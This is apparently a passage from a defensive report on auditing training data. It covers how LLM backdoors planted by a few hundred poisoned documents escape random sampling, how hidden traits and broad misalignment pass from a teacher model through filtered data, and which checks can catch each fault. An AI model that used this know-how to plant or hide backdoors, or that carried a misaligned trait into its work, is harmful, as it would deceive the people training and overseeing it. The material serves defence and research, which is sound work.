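*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that inspecting the data cannot detect backdoor triggers in general, because a trigger may be indistinguishable from a natural feature. In one experiment, a planted trigger led an image classifier to treat hats as a sign of cats. The paper also found that tennis balls act as a trigger in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, although nobody planted them. They are so closely tied to their own category that adding one to another picture can change the classifier's answer. A detector that used only the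 data would have no basis for classifying just the hats as an attack.

Every defence therefore assumes something about the clean data or the attack. Some assume that planted examples form a separate group inside a trained network. Others assume that the trigger is small, or that planted examples do not help the model on clean data. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. Khaddaj and colleagues assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, the one for which an extra example changes the model most. Their method worked against a range of standard attacks, but estimating the strength of each feature requires training many models, so it is not a quick check of the data.

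Traceable provenance gives evidence that a record's contents cannot. If a robot computes a digital fingerprint of each episode as it saves the file, any later change to the file will produce a different fingerprint. This does not protect against data that was already false when the robot saved it.

### A few documents in a very large collection

Tampering with a tiny share of a language model's training data can be enough to corrupt the model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on amounts of text proportional to their size. They planted documents meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text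 as the smallest. The planted documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

The earlier arithmetic for rare actions suggests why adding more clean text may not help. If a trigger phrase appears in no clean document, the model learns about it only from the planted documents, however small their share of the collection.

The result is bad news for checks that read a random sample. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of 250 documents, reviewers must read a share *f* of the collection for which

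1 − (1 − f)²⁵⁰ = 0.95

To have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 250 planted documents, a reviewer would have to sample about 1.2% of the collection, whatever its size. If the documents for the largest model averaged 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), the collection would hold about 260 million documents and the reviewer would have to read about 3.1 million. A sample of 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of including a planted document, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it. The planted documents in this experiment contained obvious gibberish, so a program that scanned the whole collection might have found them, but it could miss tampering that reads like ordinary text.

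Souly and colleagues tested a narrow set of behaviours and did not establish whether the backdoors would survive realistic further training. In a related experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), which studied planted preferences instead of triggers, found that instruction tuning left about 40% of the effect in its smallest model and less than 15% in its two largest.

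Other work suggests that the number of planted examples needed may not be constant. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poisoning depends on its size and on how far training has progressed. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that adding clean examples weakened the effect when there were few planted examples. With more planted examples, the effect persisted even among hundreds of thousands of clean ones, so a team cannot rely on dilution to remove it.

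### Traits that pass through filtered data

Even reading every record may not reveal a fault. In 2025, Cloud and co-workers reported subliminal learning, in which a student language model picks up a trait from data that a teacher model generated and that have nothing to do with the trait. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises the experiment. Cloud and co-workers instructed a teacher to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait and trained a student on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. A broadly misaligned teacher also passed on its misalignment through filtered numbers.

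The effect mainly requires that teacher and student share a base model, the network from which both were made. The same weights influence which numbers a model chooses and which animal it names as its favourite, so training the student to match the teacher's numbers can also pull its other behaviour towards the teacher's. Under the original theory, as described by Madl (2026) in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, a training step on the teacher's output either moves such a student towards the teacher or is neutral, but the theory does not predict how far. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms that the effect is most consistent when both models have the same origin.

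Gisler and colleagues had a teacher model paraphrase 1,000 statements unrelated to animals and used a second model to reject any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Students of a teacher that favored dolphins chose dolphins 19 points more often than students of a neutral one. When the original sentences insulted dolphins, the increase was 18 points. For eagles, the increases were 11 and 13 points, but for three other animals the effect was small or not statistically significant. All of these tests used the same small model as both teacher and student.

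Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) reply in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the network and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their experiments on open models, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the standing instructions that accompany each conversation. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers when the instructions matched those used in training, but in only 13% when there were none, compared with 9% before training. This fragility makes subliminal learning a less reliable route for an attacker, but it also means that a test could miss the effect if its instructions differ from those used in training.

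It is also hard to predict which trait to test for. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how much training raised the probability of each of 30 possible answers. In 75% of their comparisons, another answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald.

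Reward scores can also carry a trait. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student trained only on its own answers, as scored by a judge model, picked up a hidden trait of the judge. An annotated log may therefore need to record which model assigned its rewards. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) extends the study of the effect beyond language alone, but none of this evidence concerns policies that control robots.

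Some methods look for the trait in the training process instead of the text. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that such data produces gradients that would push a model's weights in directions correlated with the one that gave the teacher its trait. They consider this promising for audits.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, start from several datasets by the same teacher and train a copy of the base model on each. They reason that the trait changes every copy by a similar amount, while useful skills vary with the task. Their method divides the average change by its variation:

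trait direction ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄

Here Δ̄ is the average change in the weights, and S describes how the changes vary between datasets. Suppose three copies move by 1.05, 0.90 and 1.05 along the trait's direction, and by 2, 6 and 10 along a skill's. The average is 1 for the trait and 6 for the skill, but dividing each average by its variance gives 200 for the trait and about 0.6 for the skill, so the trait stands out.

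The method recovered animal preferences without prior information about what they were, and removing the direction it found had almost no effect on the students' performance. However, it returns a direction even when there is no trait, so a person has to amplify that direction and see how the model's behaviour changes. It also requires training, so a team cannot use it as a check beforehand. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where data came from and testing the model that generated them. Using a teacher with a different base model should reduce the risk further, but evidence on transfer between different models is mixed.

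### Matching faults with outside evidence

The table pairs common faults with the check most likely to find them. Checks of the log work well for the faults in the first two rows.

| Fault | Check of the log | Chance of detection | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible joint angle | Fixed physical limits | Near certain if the limits are right | Remove or repair the record |
| Wrong instruction on a minority of episodes | Comparison with similar episodes | 99% in one test on real-robot data | Correct the label |
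| Success stored as a failure | Valid values, recalculated returns | None | Video or a second sensor |
| Calibration error in every record | Joint angles against hand position | None if both come from the faulty sensor | Measure a known point |
| Missing events | Gaps in episode numbers | None if nobody numbered the attempts | Robot counters, incident reports, staged tests |
| Unrecorded cause | Statistical tests on the log | None without further assumptions | Randomised actions, or operators who see only the policy's view |
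| Reward for the wrong outcome | Recalculated rewards | None | Independent judgement of results |
| Conditions that changed later | Dates and version numbers | Low, since they show only that a change is possible | Fresh data and trials |
| Tampering that looks ordinary | Outlier detection | Depends on the attack | Traceable provenance |
| 250 planted documents | Random sample of 1.2% | 95% for drawing one, less for recognising it | Scan every document and track its source |
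| Trait from a teacher model | Content filter | Filters failed in the experiments above | Test the teacher, or use a different base model |

Tests of the trained policy can help in most rows, because they can expose bad behaviour whatever its cause. But they cover only the conditions that someone tries. A policy that passes a hundred trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of about 3%, and a backdoor may not activate in any of them if nobody supplies the trigger.

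### Do checks give false assurance?

A clean report may make a team less careful about faults the check cannot detect. In Madl's experiments, a score computed before training predicted almost perfectly whether a hidden trait would pass to the student model in a small network built for the purpose. On one of the language models, the score did no better than chance, missing 70% of the transfers at a false-alarm rate of 20%. Madl found no validated check before training for any naturally occurring form of the effect, and warns that an audit used outside the setting where it works "can give false assurance".

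How much a passed check should reassure depends on its chance of finding the fault. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a log contains a certain fault, and the check never raises a false alarm. If it would find the fault half the time, a pass lowers the chance to

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 5%

If a check cannot detect a fault that had a 10% chance of being present, the chance is still 10% after the data passes. A team that reads the pass as a general certificate of quality misjudges the risk of that fault, but the check has not made the fault more likely.

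Checks that take little effort are still worthwhile because common faults can do a lot of harm. The BridgeData V2 fix and the corrected instructions of Holk and colleagues both improved real robots, and neither required a theory of hidden causes or a defence against an attacker. Changing the report answers the objection better than skipping the check does. Next to each test that the log passed, the team can list the faults that the test could not have found and any outside evidence it has about them.
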